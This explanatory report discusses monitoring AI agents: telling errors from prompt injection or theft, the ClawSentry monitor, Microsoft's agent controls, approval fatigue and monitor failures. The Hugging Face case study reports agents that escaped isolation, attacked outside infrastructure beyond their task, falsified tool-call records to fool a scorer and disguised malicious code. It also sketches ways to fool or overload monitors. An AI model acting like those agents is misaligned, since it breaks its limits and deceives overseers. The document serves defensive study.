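If reviewers checked a sample of 3,000 actions and found none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 actions and find none harmful. At one minute each, that is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. They would also have to recognise harmful actions, which is difficult if the log omits the agent's task.

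Precision is much easier to measure, because analysts already investigate alarms and can record what they find. If they investigate 200 randomly chosen alarms and three turn out to be real, precision is about 1.5%. To estimate the detection rate, the company can stage harmless test attacks, such as having the support agent read invented customer records. These tests measure how well the monitor catches the attacks the testers thought of, but not how often real attacks occur.

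## Telling a mistake from malicious activity

An analyst who confirms that an alarm points to real activity still has to find out what caused the activity. Suppose the support agent exports 6,000 customer records and e-mails the file to an outside address it has never used. The log contains one export, one message and no refused calls, and at least seven different causes could have produced those entries.

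| Cause | What happened | Whose intent is in question |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate new task | A manager told the agent to send the list to the company's new mailing firm | The manager's, until someone confirms the request |
| Misunderstanding | The manager wanted the firm to know how many customers there are, and the agent sent their records | The manager's, because the question is what they meant |
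| Faulty configuration | An engineer mistyped the address for the agent's monthly report | The engineer's, if the error might be deliberate |
| Overreach | The company's mail service was down, so the agent gave the list to an outside service to get a newsletter out on time | The manager's, because the question is what they had authorised |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a customer's ticket asked for the list | The author of the hidden text |
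| Stolen credentials | A thief used the agent's key | The thief's |
| Malicious user | The manager ordered the export in order to sell the list | The manager's |

Injection, theft and malicious users lead to malicious activity, while misunderstandings, faulty configurations and overreach lead to erroneous activity. Overreach fits the erroneous category least well, because the agent may have gone beyond clear instructions to finish its task.

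Causes can also combine. An engineer might mistakenly give the support agent access to the payroll, and an attacker might then use that access through an injected instruction. The company would need to correct the setting and look for the attacker.

### Evidence that separates the causes

It is usually best to start by finding where the instruction came from. An investigator can search the application's log for the first appearance of the outside address. If it first appears in a customer's ticket, injection becomes much more likely. If it comes from a settings file, the investigator should be able to find out who edited the file from its change history. If the export is in the database's log but there is no matching tool call in the application's log, someone may have used the agent's key from another program.

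An instruction from the manager's account is harder to interpret, because an honest manager and a dishonest one could type the same words. An instruction from outside doesn't prove an attack either, since customers' tickets are full of legitimate requests and a mailing firm may write to say where to send the list.

The investigator can then compare the action with the task. A ticket about one late refund, for example, gives the agent no reason to export every customer's record. An action caused by a misunderstanding often partly fits the task, as when the agent sends the right firm far too much data. But if an attacker could have influenced the task description, an action that fits it well is only weak evidence that nothing malicious happened.

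What the agent does after a refusal can also help. If the database had refused the export, a misconfigured monthly job would probably have made the same request a month later. An agent that had misread its instructions might have reported the problem and stopped. An agent that tries one route after another is more likely to be overreaching or following an attacker's instruction, but persistence doesn't distinguish between those two. For example, the coding agent that Sophos observed switching download tools after a block was only trying to install Python.

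Where the data went is strong evidence when the company can identify who owns the destination. A mailing firm with a signed contract suggests a legitimate task, while a free mailbox opened the day before suggests theft. But a mistyped address can also send data to a stranger, and an attack can go through a trusted service, as EchoLeak did when it sent its request through one of Microsoft's own.

Concealment makes an innocent explanation less likely. A typing error would not explain why an agent split a file into small pieces, gave it a misleading name or deleted the log afterwards. The investigator should also ask whom the agent was hiding its actions from, because an agent may try to deceive an automated check without trying to deceive people.

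The most direct way to test whether an injected instruction caused the agent's behaviour is to replay the task without it. The investigator gives a copy of the agent the same model, prompt, memory and stored tool results. The copy uses simulated tools, so no data can leave the company. The investigator runs it with and without the suspect sentence in the ticket.

One run with the sentence and one without it aren't enough, because a model can respond differently to identical input. If the copy exports the list in nine of ten runs with the sentence and in none of ten without it, the sentence very probably contributed to the export. Even so, zero exports in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true export rate of up to about 26% without the sentence. The copy may also request data that the original agent never retrieved, and then the investigator has no stored result to supply.

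Replay can identify the text that caused an action but not why its author wrote it. If the mailing firm's honest letter asked for the list, removing the letter would stop the export, just as removing a malicious one would. If a thief used the agent's key from another program, replay would reveal little, because the agent's model didn't produce the action.

Provenance analysis traces an effect back through the events that led to it. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) list its use in forensics among the security methods that demand too much human effort, but they expect AI agents to make such methods more practical.

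### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how several pieces of evidence should change an analyst's estimate. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each cause and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if that cause is the true one. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the results add up to 100%:

`P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / sum of these products`

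The following invented numbers are for alarms about unusual exports, grouped by cause into legitimate change, error, and manipulation by an outsider. The investigator first traces the instruction behind one export to an outside document, then finds that the agent has never sent anything to the recipient before.

| | Legitimate change | Error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
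| Likelihood of an instruction from an outside document | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after tracing the instruction** | **65%** | **12%** | **23%** |
| Likelihood of a never-seen recipient | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| **Probability after both findings** | **8%** | **4%** | **88%** |

For the outside document, the three products are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. They add up to 0.069, so the probability of manipulation is 0.016 / 0.069, or 23%. A legitimate change is still the most likely explanation at that point, so an analyst who stopped there would probably clear the agent.

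The result depends heavily on the prior. If manipulation causes 0.2% of these alarms instead of 2%, and legitimate changes make up the difference, the same two findings give a 42% probability of manipulation instead of 88%.

The calculation also assumes that the two findings are independent for any given cause, which may not be true. For example, when a mailing firm writes to say where it wants the list sent, its letter is an outside document and its address is likely to be new. If 30% of legitimate changes that start with an outside document involve a new recipient, instead of 2%, the probability of manipulation falls to 41% and a legitimate change becomes the most likely cause, at 57%.

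Neither finding helps much to distinguish an error from a legitimate change. Together they multiply the odds of manipulation versus legitimate change by 16 × 30 = 480, but the odds of error versus legitimate change by only 2 × 2.5 = 5. To tell an error from a legitimate change, the analyst needs to know what the person who set the task wanted.

The simplest check is to ask the manager whether they wanted the export. Suppose they say they never did. The analyst would expect that answer in 2% of legitimate changes (because the analyst asked the wrong manager, say), 90% of errors and 95% of manipulations. From the original priors, this answer alone raises the probability of error from 8% to 66%, while manipulation and legitimate change are each at about 17%. A malicious manager would give the same answer, but this example doesn't include that cause.

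### A detector that infers goals

Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, built a detector that estimates what a person is trying to achieve and rates their behaviour as less suspicious when there is an innocent explanation. They tested it on simulated employees, not AI agents.

Their simulated organisation has 30 ordinary employees, four with privileged access and eight malicious insiders. At each step they may log in, query a database, export files or send e-mail. From each person's actions so far, the software calculates the probability of several possible goals, such as stealing backups. The highest probability becomes the intent score, and the software multiplies it by 0.85 for each approved event that offers an innocent explanation:

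`intent = highest goal probability × 0.85^n`

Three approved events lower an intent score of 0.8 to 0.49. The software calculates a weighted sum of the intent score and the scores for departures from the person's baseline, comparison with peers, and suspicious e-mail. The stricter versions confirm an alarm only if this total crosses a threshold and at least two kinds of evidence support the alarm, so inferred intent alone cannot confirm one.

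Kausar and colleagues compared four versions, with ten runs of each.

| Version | Insiders found | Share of accused people who were insiders | False confirmed alarms per run | Average steps to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and baselines | 95% | 41% | 33.7 | 20 |
| With inferred intent and e-mail analysis | 100% | 63% | 49.3 | 16 |
| With innocent explanations, peer comparison and the two-evidence rule | 84% | 97% | 0.2 | 53 |
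| With an e-mail classifier trained on real company mail | 90% | 100% | 0 | 83 |

The version that introduced inferred intent, along with e-mail analysis, found every insider but raised nearly 50% more false alarms. The next version raised almost none but took more than three times as long to confirm an insider. Because it added several features at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the discount for innocent explanations contributed. Kausar and colleagues say they have not measured the separate effect of inferred intent either.

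At least one of the timing figures looks wrong. For the version with the trained classifier, the longest delay before detection averaged 256 steps, although each run is supposed to last 240 steps and the attacks start only after the first 60.

The larger problem is that the intent scores depend on the simulation. The simulated employees have explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which help to generate the scores, whereas a real company has only records of what people did. When the researchers turned to CERT r4.2, a public collection of logs, they had to leave out inferred goals because the logs don't include any. The detector still produced only 6 false alarms a day, compared with about 80 for the simpler rules. It found 81% of the insiders, but only 58% of the people it flagged were insiders.

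The simulation also includes no one who causes harm by accident, so it tests whether the detector can distinguish malicious insiders from people doing legitimate work, but not whether it can recognise a mistake.

The researchers also did not simulate an insider who exploits the discount. Seven approved events would lower an intent score of 0.8 to below 0.30, the software's threshold for intent. An attacker could try the same with an AI agent by planting false approvals in a ticket. A monitor should therefore count an approval only if it comes from a system that neither the agent nor the ticket's author can write to.

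### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case because the agents' actions looked malicious, but no person seems to have wanted the harm. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report.

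OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must hack one target program per task through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

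The agents did not need to break into Hugging Face to pass. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automated scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a calculated flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

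Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

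The usual evidence is mixed in this case. The agents' instructions came from OpenAI's tasks and from other agents on the message board, and no outsider seems to have supplied them. This weighs against injection and theft of the agents' credentials. The agents passed what they took to one another, as one would expect if they wanted it for the benchmark.

On the other hand, the attack did not fit the task, and some agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." After Hugging Face blocked its connections, one agent planned to try others that might look like home internet connections.

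Agents also often concealed what they had done, mostly from the scorer. They developed ways to falsify the record of their tool calls so that they would appear to have obtained the flag properly. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about deceiving people, but one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described the code as temporary network diagnostics.

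The investigators could not use replay to answer the question for the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, likewise said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Willison (2026) goes further, calling the attack accidental in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

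"Erroneous" is still a better label than "malicious", since both depend on what people intended. Several faults contributed to the attack, including impossible tasks, failed isolation and a false assumption about the scorer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

However, "accidental" is misleading because it suggests that the agents did not recognise the limits of their task, and at least some of them did. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another identified the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. A third vetoed a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

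The attack is most accurately described as overreach, because the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they could use only the specified vulnerability. A company that recorded it as a misunderstanding might respond by writing clearer instructions, although the agents already knew the limit.

Hugging Face's security staff could not have reached this conclusion from their own logs, which would have shown stolen credentials, malicious uploads and disguised code but not the reasoning behind them. It was sensible to assume the activity was malicious until they had evidence from OpenAI.

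### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the support agent why it exported the customer list is quick, but the model generates its answer afterwards, as the Replit agent did when it explained its deletion. The answer may give a plausible reason that played no part in the export. A question such as "Did the ticket trick you?" is also leading.

An injected instruction can also shape the agent's explanation. The hidden sentence in the ticket might end with "if anyone asks, the finance team requested this". If the ticket is still in the model's input when the analyst asks, the agent may repeat the false explanation for the same reason it carried out the export.

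Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because nobody had yet asked it to justify its actions. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents worked hard to falsify their tool calls but showed no interest in altering their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Their reasoning is therefore more credible than if they had expected the scorer to read it.

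The record of actions was less trustworthy than usual because at least 96 transcripts contained a falsified tool call. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused returned "SPOOFTEST" at once. The investigators found only small, obvious tests like this one, but they could not rule out subtler cases. An analyst should therefore check an agent's account against logs that the agent cannot change, such as the database's.

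A second AI model may be a biased judge. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents. Its accounts often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. Its description of the disguised code did not make clear that the act was, in the investigators' words, "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive".

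Another copy of the model reviewed the same episode and suggested that the original account might have made the act sound too serious, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents, many of which were taking part in the attack. This is a warning for companies that hope to automate investigations, although a review on this scale in six days would have been impossible without AI.

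An agent's explanation can still give an investigator somewhere to look. If the support agent answers that the list was requested in a particular ticket, the investigator can open the ticket and check.

### Whether the intent matters

One view is that a security team does not need to establish intent before it acts, because customers' records are equally exposed whether they were stolen or sent out through a typing error. The Hugging Face case supports this. According to Willison, Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it to request this. OpenAI learned only then that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

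This is a good argument for acting before the investigation is complete, but the cause still affects what the team needs to contain. Suspending the support agent's software does not stop a thief who has copied its key. If the instruction came from a document, other agents may soon read it. A malicious manager may switch to another agent.

The cause matters even more when choosing a repair. A company can replace a stolen key, correct a wrong address or remove an injected document, but none of these repairs would have fixed the Hugging Face agents' behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as a failure of security.

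OpenAI has since announced stricter alignment requirements, better isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning. The alignment requirements make sense only if the models' own behaviour was at fault, whereas better isolation would have been a reasonable response to almost any cause.

The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate their most serious incidents in this way, by finding out which "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how those motives arose from the agent's training and the conditions it worked in.

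Liability depends on both people's intent and the care they took. A manager who sells the customer list may face dismissal or prosecution, but one whose clear request an agent misread has probably done nothing wrong. The company that runs the agent may still be liable even if nobody meant harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Those signs would be relevant to judging whether the company had been careless, whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

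Intent should matter less when a company decides whether to tell the people affected. They need to know which data left the company and when, even if the cause was a typing error. But the cause can change the advice they need, because a thief is more likely to misuse bank details than a mailing firm that received them by mistake.

Finding the cause can also take much longer than establishing that data was exposed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, but Wijk and colleagues did not publish their findings on the agents' motives until 26 August. A company can send an early notice that describes the cause as unknown and correct it later. If it waits for a full explanation, the people affected may lose the chance to protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

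### Recording the verdict

After the investigation, the analyst has to enter a verdict in the monitoring system. Microsoft's Entra offers three verdicts for a flagged agent (confirm compromised, confirm safe and dismiss), none of which is specifically for an honest mistake.

| Finding | Closest verdict | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Compromised | None |
| Prompt injection | Compromised | The key is still secret, and the document that misled the agent may still be in use |
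| Malicious user | Compromised | The verdict is about the agent, but the user is to blame |
| Misunderstanding, faulty configuration or overreach | Dismissed, after the repair | The case looks the same as a harmless one |
| Legitimate task that will recur | Safe | A later theft that looks similar may go unnoticed |
| Legitimate task that happens once | Dismissed | None |

According to Microsoft, confirming a compromise also triggers any access policy the organization has configured to block high-risk agents. "Safe" is for false positives and tells Entra to avoid similar alarms. "Dismissed" is for risks that no longer apply and for what Microsoft calls a benign true positive, which is harmless activity that the system was right to flag.

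For a mistake, "safe" would be the worst choice, because the company wants to know if it happens again. "Compromised" can be useful temporarily if it blocks an agent that is still causing damage, but later investigators would then look for an attacker. An administrator who only wants to stop the agent can disable it instead, which prevents all its sign-ins without giving a cause. "Dismissed" fits best once someone has repaired the problem.

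Wrong verdicts can also make later detection worse. Kausar and colleagues' detector raises a person's trust score by 0.05 after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.18 after each confirmed attack. A higher trust score raises the threshold for the next alarm. The simulation uses the insiders' true identities, so it never makes these adjustments for the wrong person. In a real company, an analyst who mistakenly cleared a thief would make the detector slightly less sensitive to that thief.

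A company should keep its own record of each case, with the probable cause, the evidence for it and the analyst's confidence. "Undetermined" should be an option for the cause, because analysts who have to choose between an attack and a false alarm will sometimes guess. Entra keeps an agent's risk detections for only 90 days, so the company also needs to export the ones it wants to compare with later cases.

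Recording mistakes separately also makes the system's measured precision more accurate. If the support agent sends 6,000 records to a mistyped address and the analyst dismisses the alarm, a count based on Entra's verdicts may include it as a false alarm, even though the system found a real leak.

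## Acting on the score while the agent is running

A monitoring system can examine an agent's action before or after it runs. In an inline check, the agent's software sends each proposed tool call to the monitor and waits for a response before running it. In offline analysis, the call runs immediately and the monitor reads the event record later. Only an inline check can prevent the action, but offline analysis has more evidence, including the result of the call and what the agent did next.

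The delay matters because agents work fast. In an invented example, the support agent reads 50 records a second from a database of 100,000 customers. The number it has read when a response takes effect is:

`records read = records per second × delay in seconds`

| Delay | Records read |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 15,000 |
| 33 minutes 20 seconds or more | All 100,000 |

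A detection that takes an hour would come too late to protect any of the records, and Entra's offline detections for user accounts can take up to 48 hours. The response adds to the delay. If the system responds by refusing the agent new access tokens, a token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, often for about an hour.

An inline check that looks at each read separately would allow every one, as access control does. The monitor needs a running count to stop the agent at, say, the 501st record. If the agent copies the whole table with one export command, the monitor has only one chance to stop it.

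Inline checks slow down harmless work too. If a ticket takes 12 tool calls and each check takes two seconds, the customer waits 24 seconds longer. Companies can therefore reserve slow inline checks for risky steps and analyse the rest afterwards. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) describes an inline check, in preview in June, that can block sensitive data in a prompt before an agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform processes it.

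### Responses from mildest to most severe

Suppose an alarm goes off after the support agent has marked a refund as paid in the customer's file but before it has sent the money.

| Response | Benefit | Cost of a false alarm | State of the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Keeps evidence without disturbing the work | Some of an analyst's time | The agent completes it |
| Slow the agent down | Limits the loss while someone investigates | Customers wait longer | The agent completes it late, unless a step times out |
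| Remove write access | Prevents changes but lets the agent answer questions | Refunds and updates stop | The file says "paid", but no money goes out |
| Ask a person | Lets someone who knows the task decide | An interruption and a wait | On hold until the person answers |
| Block the action | Stops the suspicious step | One legitimate step fails | Incomplete, and the agent may retry or try another route |
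| Suspend the agent | Stops all its activity | Every ticket it was handling stops | Incomplete until someone finishes or reverses it |
| Revoke its credentials and those of agents it started | Also stops a thief with a copy of the key | The longest interruption, because staff must issue new keys | Incomplete, and its sub-agents may have stopped at different steps |

Slowing an agent down hinders data theft much more than ordinary work. With a limit of one record every ten seconds, the agent's usual 250 records take about 42 minutes spread over the day, while stealing 6,000 takes almost 17 hours. The limit doesn't help if a single command can export many records at once.

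Removing write access helps when an agent might make bad payments or configuration changes. It does little against data theft if the agent can still read records and send messages. In the EchoLeak attack, for example, Copilot only had to write an answer to leak data.

A suspended agent may still have an injected instruction in its saved conversation. If the company resumes the agent from the same point, it may continue the attack, so restarting the task without the suspect text is safer. Staff also need a list of completed steps, or they may repeat one, such as paying a refund.

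Disabling an agent's account may not remove its permissions. According to Microsoft's security recommendations for Entra, a disabled agent cannot obtain new tokens, but its permissions and group memberships remain in the directory. If an administrator re-enables the agent by mistake, or an attacker does, it can use them again without a new approval. After a confirmed theft, the company should also delete the permissions.

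Sub-agents with their own keys may keep running after the company revokes their parent's key, so the company needs the delegation chain in the event record to find them. Giving the agent its own identity limits the damage from a false alarm. If the agent uses an employee's account, revoking access locks out the employee too.

### Choosing a response

A response is worth its cost when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the expected cost of disturbing harmless work:

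`p·s·L > (1−p)·C`

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss if nobody acts, s is the share of that loss the response prevents, and C is the cost of applying the response to a harmless task. In a hypothetical case, L is $10,000. Slowing the agent down prevents 60% of the loss, and suspending it prevents 95%. If the alarm is false, slowing the agent down costs $1 and suspending it costs $200.

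| Chance that the alarm is real | Net benefit of slowing down | Net benefit of suspending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 | −$190 |
| 1% | $59 | −$103 |
| 10% | $599 | $770 |

Suspension is the better choice when the chance exceeds about 5%. So when most alarms are false, a company should mainly use less disruptive, reversible responses and save suspension for cases with stronger evidence or larger potential losses. The calculation needs an actual probability, which an uncalibrated risk score does not provide.

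### ClawSentry

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source monitor that combines inline checks with later analysis. The monitor works with four coding-agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, and is designed mainly to stop malicious skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. ClawSentry reviews each package before the agent first uses it. Then, before each tool call, the agent's software waits for ClawSentry to return "allow", "block" or "defer", which means asking a person.

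The check has up to three stages.

1. Fixed rules examine every call. They immediately rate a dangerous command as critical and a plain read of an ordinary working file as low risk.
2. If the meaning of a call is unclear, a language model reviews it with the help of 25 known attack patterns. The model can raise the risk, but it can lower it only with a validated clearance for that particular call, and it cannot overturn a firm finding by the rules.
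3. If the call is still unclear, another model-based reviewer examines files and the session's history over several steps. It has no tools for running commands, changing files or using the network.

Unless a rule settles the matter first, the first stage calculates a score S from six components:

`B = 0.40·max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + 0.25·D₄ + 0.15·D₅`

`S = B·(1 + 0.70·D₆/3)`

The first three components rate the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command. ClawSentry uses only the largest of these, so it doesn't count the same danger three times. D₄ measures recent risk in the session, D₅ reflects how little the agent is trusted, and D₆ measures signs of prompt injection. In the high-security setting used for testing, a score of 0.50 is medium, 1.20 is high and 1.80 is critical.

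D₄ also depends on how often the agent calls its tools. By default:

- 10 calls to one tool within 5 seconds set D₄ to 2
- 20 calls to one tool within 60 seconds set it to at least 1
- 60 calls in total within 60 seconds set it to at least 1

If D₄ is 2 and the other components are 0, the score is 0.50, which is the medium threshold. Also raising D₆ to 3 brings the score only to 0.85, so high speed and signs of injection are not enough for a high rating unless there is also a dangerous tool, target or command, or an untrusted agent.

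Operators can change these limits, but ClawSentry does not learn them from the agent's history. An agent that made 19 look-ups a minute would stay below all three limits and still read 6,000 records in a little over five hours. ClawSentry also applies its shortcut for plain reads before it calculates the score, so a rapid series of such reads might never count as unusual. A company would need behaviour analytics alongside ClawSentry to catch the support agent.

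Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on a public set of 155 attacks with five combinations of agent software and model, and on 58 harmless tasks with four of those combinations.

| Result | Without ClawSentry | With ClawSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 33.5–49.7% | 9.1–15.0% |
| Tasks completed with a malicious skill present | 20.6–42.6% | 15.6–30.1% |
| Tasks completed with harmless skills | 100% | 98.7% |

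The reduction in successful attacks is large, but the researchers took the first two figures in the "without" column from the benchmark's publishers instead of repeating those runs. They also excluded 34 of the 155 protected cases for Claude Code with the model GLM-5.1 because of technical faults. In the unlikely case that all 34 were successful attacks, the success rate would be 32% instead of 12%, close to the 33.5% without protection.

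ClawSentry caused only a minority of the task failures. In a separate comparison of 60 tasks, the agent completed 30 with a harmless skill, 19 with a malicious skill and no monitor, and 15 with the malicious skill and ClawSentry. The test also treated every "defer" as a block, whereas a person might have approved some of those actions.

Another comparison tested three responses to a skill that ClawSentry flags. Attacks succeeded in 8% of cases when it refused the skill, 11% when it warned the agent during the task, and 25% when it only added a warning to the skill's documentation. The documentation warning was clearly less effective than the other two. The difference between refusing the skill and warning the agent during the task is about one attack, which is weak evidence that refusal works better.

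Blocking works better if the monitor keeps a record of what it has blocked. ClawSentry logs each forbidden effect, such as deleting a password file, and checks for later attempts to achieve it with another command or tool. In one test, 13% of attacks succeeded with the record and 19% without it.

The researchers report how often ClawSentry needs a language model, but not how many seconds it takes. In 300 test runs, the rules examined 8,310 events, of which 1,036 went to the second stage and 114 to the third. The total of 1,150 reviews equals 13.8% of the number of events. If each review took two seconds (an invented figure), they would take 38 minutes in total, compared with 4.6 hours for reviewing every event. The count leaves out 689 reviews of skill packages, and a third-stage review probably takes longer than a second-stage one.

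ClawSentry also analyses the results of completed actions, for example to find passwords or hidden instructions in a tool's output. This analysis can make the check on the next action stricter only if it finishes before that action arrives. The researchers did not measure how often it finishes in time.

None of the attackers in these tests knew ClawSentry's rules, but a real attacker could study them because its code is public, as is that of NEXUS. The test software also declared in advance which files each task needed to read and write. A company would have to supply these declarations itself to expect similar results.

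### Microsoft's access controls for agents

Microsoft's older control, risk-based Conditional Access for agents, uses Entra's risk levels. When an agent requests an access token, Entra can refuse the request if the agent's risk is high, but an administrator must first create a policy for this. Microsoft warns that without one, Entra records the risk but continues to issue tokens.

A policy can also miss some agents. Some agents need a user account to reach older systems. Entra treats that account as separate from the agent's own identity, and a policy for one does not cover the other. Entra also cannot evaluate calls that bypass it, such as those of a local agent that logs in to a database with a stored password.

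*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced Dynamic Conditional Access alongside Dynamic Agent Risk on 19 October 2026. Dynamic Conditional Access changes what an agent may do as the agent's risk changes. The possible restrictions include blocking writes but not reads, narrowing access to data, limiting network connections and requiring a person's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job*. At the highest risk levels, the system can isolate the agent or stop it.

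In Microsoft's example of the expense-claims agent that reads a hidden instruction, the system could take away the agent's permission to approve claims but still let it review them. This is much less disruptive than refusing every token, but Help Net Security's account includes no measurements of how quickly or accurately the system responds.

Many of these controls were not yet finished products in November 2026.

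| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Risk-based Conditional Access for agents | General availability announced from early July |
| Execution Containers, which isolate a running agent | General availability announced in early October |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | Preview announced on 17 November |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced on 19 October; release status unclear |
| Guardian Agents | Announced on 19 October; release status unclear |

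The July date comes from a Microsoft licensing notice, and a June copy of Microsoft's documentation still labelled Conditional Access for agents a preview, so customers should check which features their licence includes. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* reports that the containers are available. At its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2026) moved Dynamic Agent Risk to preview and said its controls for agents on employees' own devices help security teams restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's access.

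Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) also announced that UEBA is generally available in Defender, its security product, as part of its tools for security operations centres. This release makes behaviour analytics more widely available but is separate from the new controls that restrict an agent while it works.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve an action is a compromise between allowing it and blocking it, and is safe only if the person reads the request. People who receive too many requests may start approving them without checking, which is called approval fatigue.

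Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and the monitor sends 1.37% of them for human review, the share of events that reached ClawSentry's third stage. Reviewers would receive 13,700 requests a day. At one minute each, these would take 228 hours, a full day's work for nearly 30 people. If the reviewers read only one request in five and recognise 90% of the harmful actions they read, they would stop 18% of the harmful actions sent to them.

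According to Mynavi News, Microsoft says security staff cannot handle every alert individually when a company runs thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents. Microsoft proposes that people set the policies and approval conditions while software handles part of the monitoring and response. This argument from scale is reasonable, but it includes no measurement of how carefully people review agents' requests.

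A company can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only about actions that are hard to reverse or affect many people. It can also let one approval cover a defined set of actions for a limited time. Approving 40 refunds listed in one table takes less effort than answering 40 separate questions, although a false refund may be easier to overlook in a long list.

The approval request should show the exact action, including the recipient and the number of records, taken from the tool call. If the agent writes the description, an injected instruction can make it describe a data export as routine. The manager who assigned the task can best recognise a misunderstanding, but should not be the only approver if they might be trying to steal the data.

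To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, the company can occasionally insert a harmless test request that they should refuse. If they approve most of these, the approval step provides little protection, and the company should block such actions or send reviewers fewer requests.

### When the monitor fails

An inline monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. A system that fails open lets agents continue without checks, while one that fails closed stops them until the monitor recovers.

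Failing open and failing closed can both cause harm. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If that downtime came in a single outage and the monitor failed open, the support agent from the invented example could read the whole database. If it failed closed, every agent that depended on it would stop, including harmless ones halfway through a payment.

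When ClawSentry's language model fails, the decision of its fixed rules stands, and any action that needed a deeper review stays blocked until it receives a valid clearance. Routine work can therefore continue. This does not cover a crash of ClawSentry itself, so the agent's software also needs a time limit for ClawSentry's reply and a default answer to use if none arrives. For the support agent, a sensible default would be to allow look-ups for the current ticket and refuse exports.

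An attacker may deliberately cause the monitor to fail, for example by making an agent produce so many unclear requests that the reviewing model reaches its usage limit. If the monitor then fails open, the attacker has disabled it without changing its settings.

Some failures are harder to notice because the monitor is still running. For example, it might receive no events after a software update or apply an empty list of rules. The company can test for this by having an agent open a decoy record every hour and checking that the alarm arrives. A bad update could also make every agent look dangerous, causing the monitor to stop all the company's agents within seconds. Limiting how many agents the monitor may suspend without a person's approval would contain the damage, but it would also slow the response to a real attack on many agents.

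### Monitoring agents that carry out containment

Microsoft's Guardian Agents would take over some decisions that analysts now make. They investigate why an agent's risk has changed, then recommend or apply restrictions. The Indian Express describes a system in which such agents supervise everything other agents do and respond in real time. People would still set the policies and make consequential decisions.

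The main argument for acting while the agent is running is that an attack may finish before an analyst opens the alarm. Microsoft (2026) compares a phishing campaign that ran for about fourteen days with comparable recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. The comparison concerns phishing, but the support agent in the invented example would finish even sooner.

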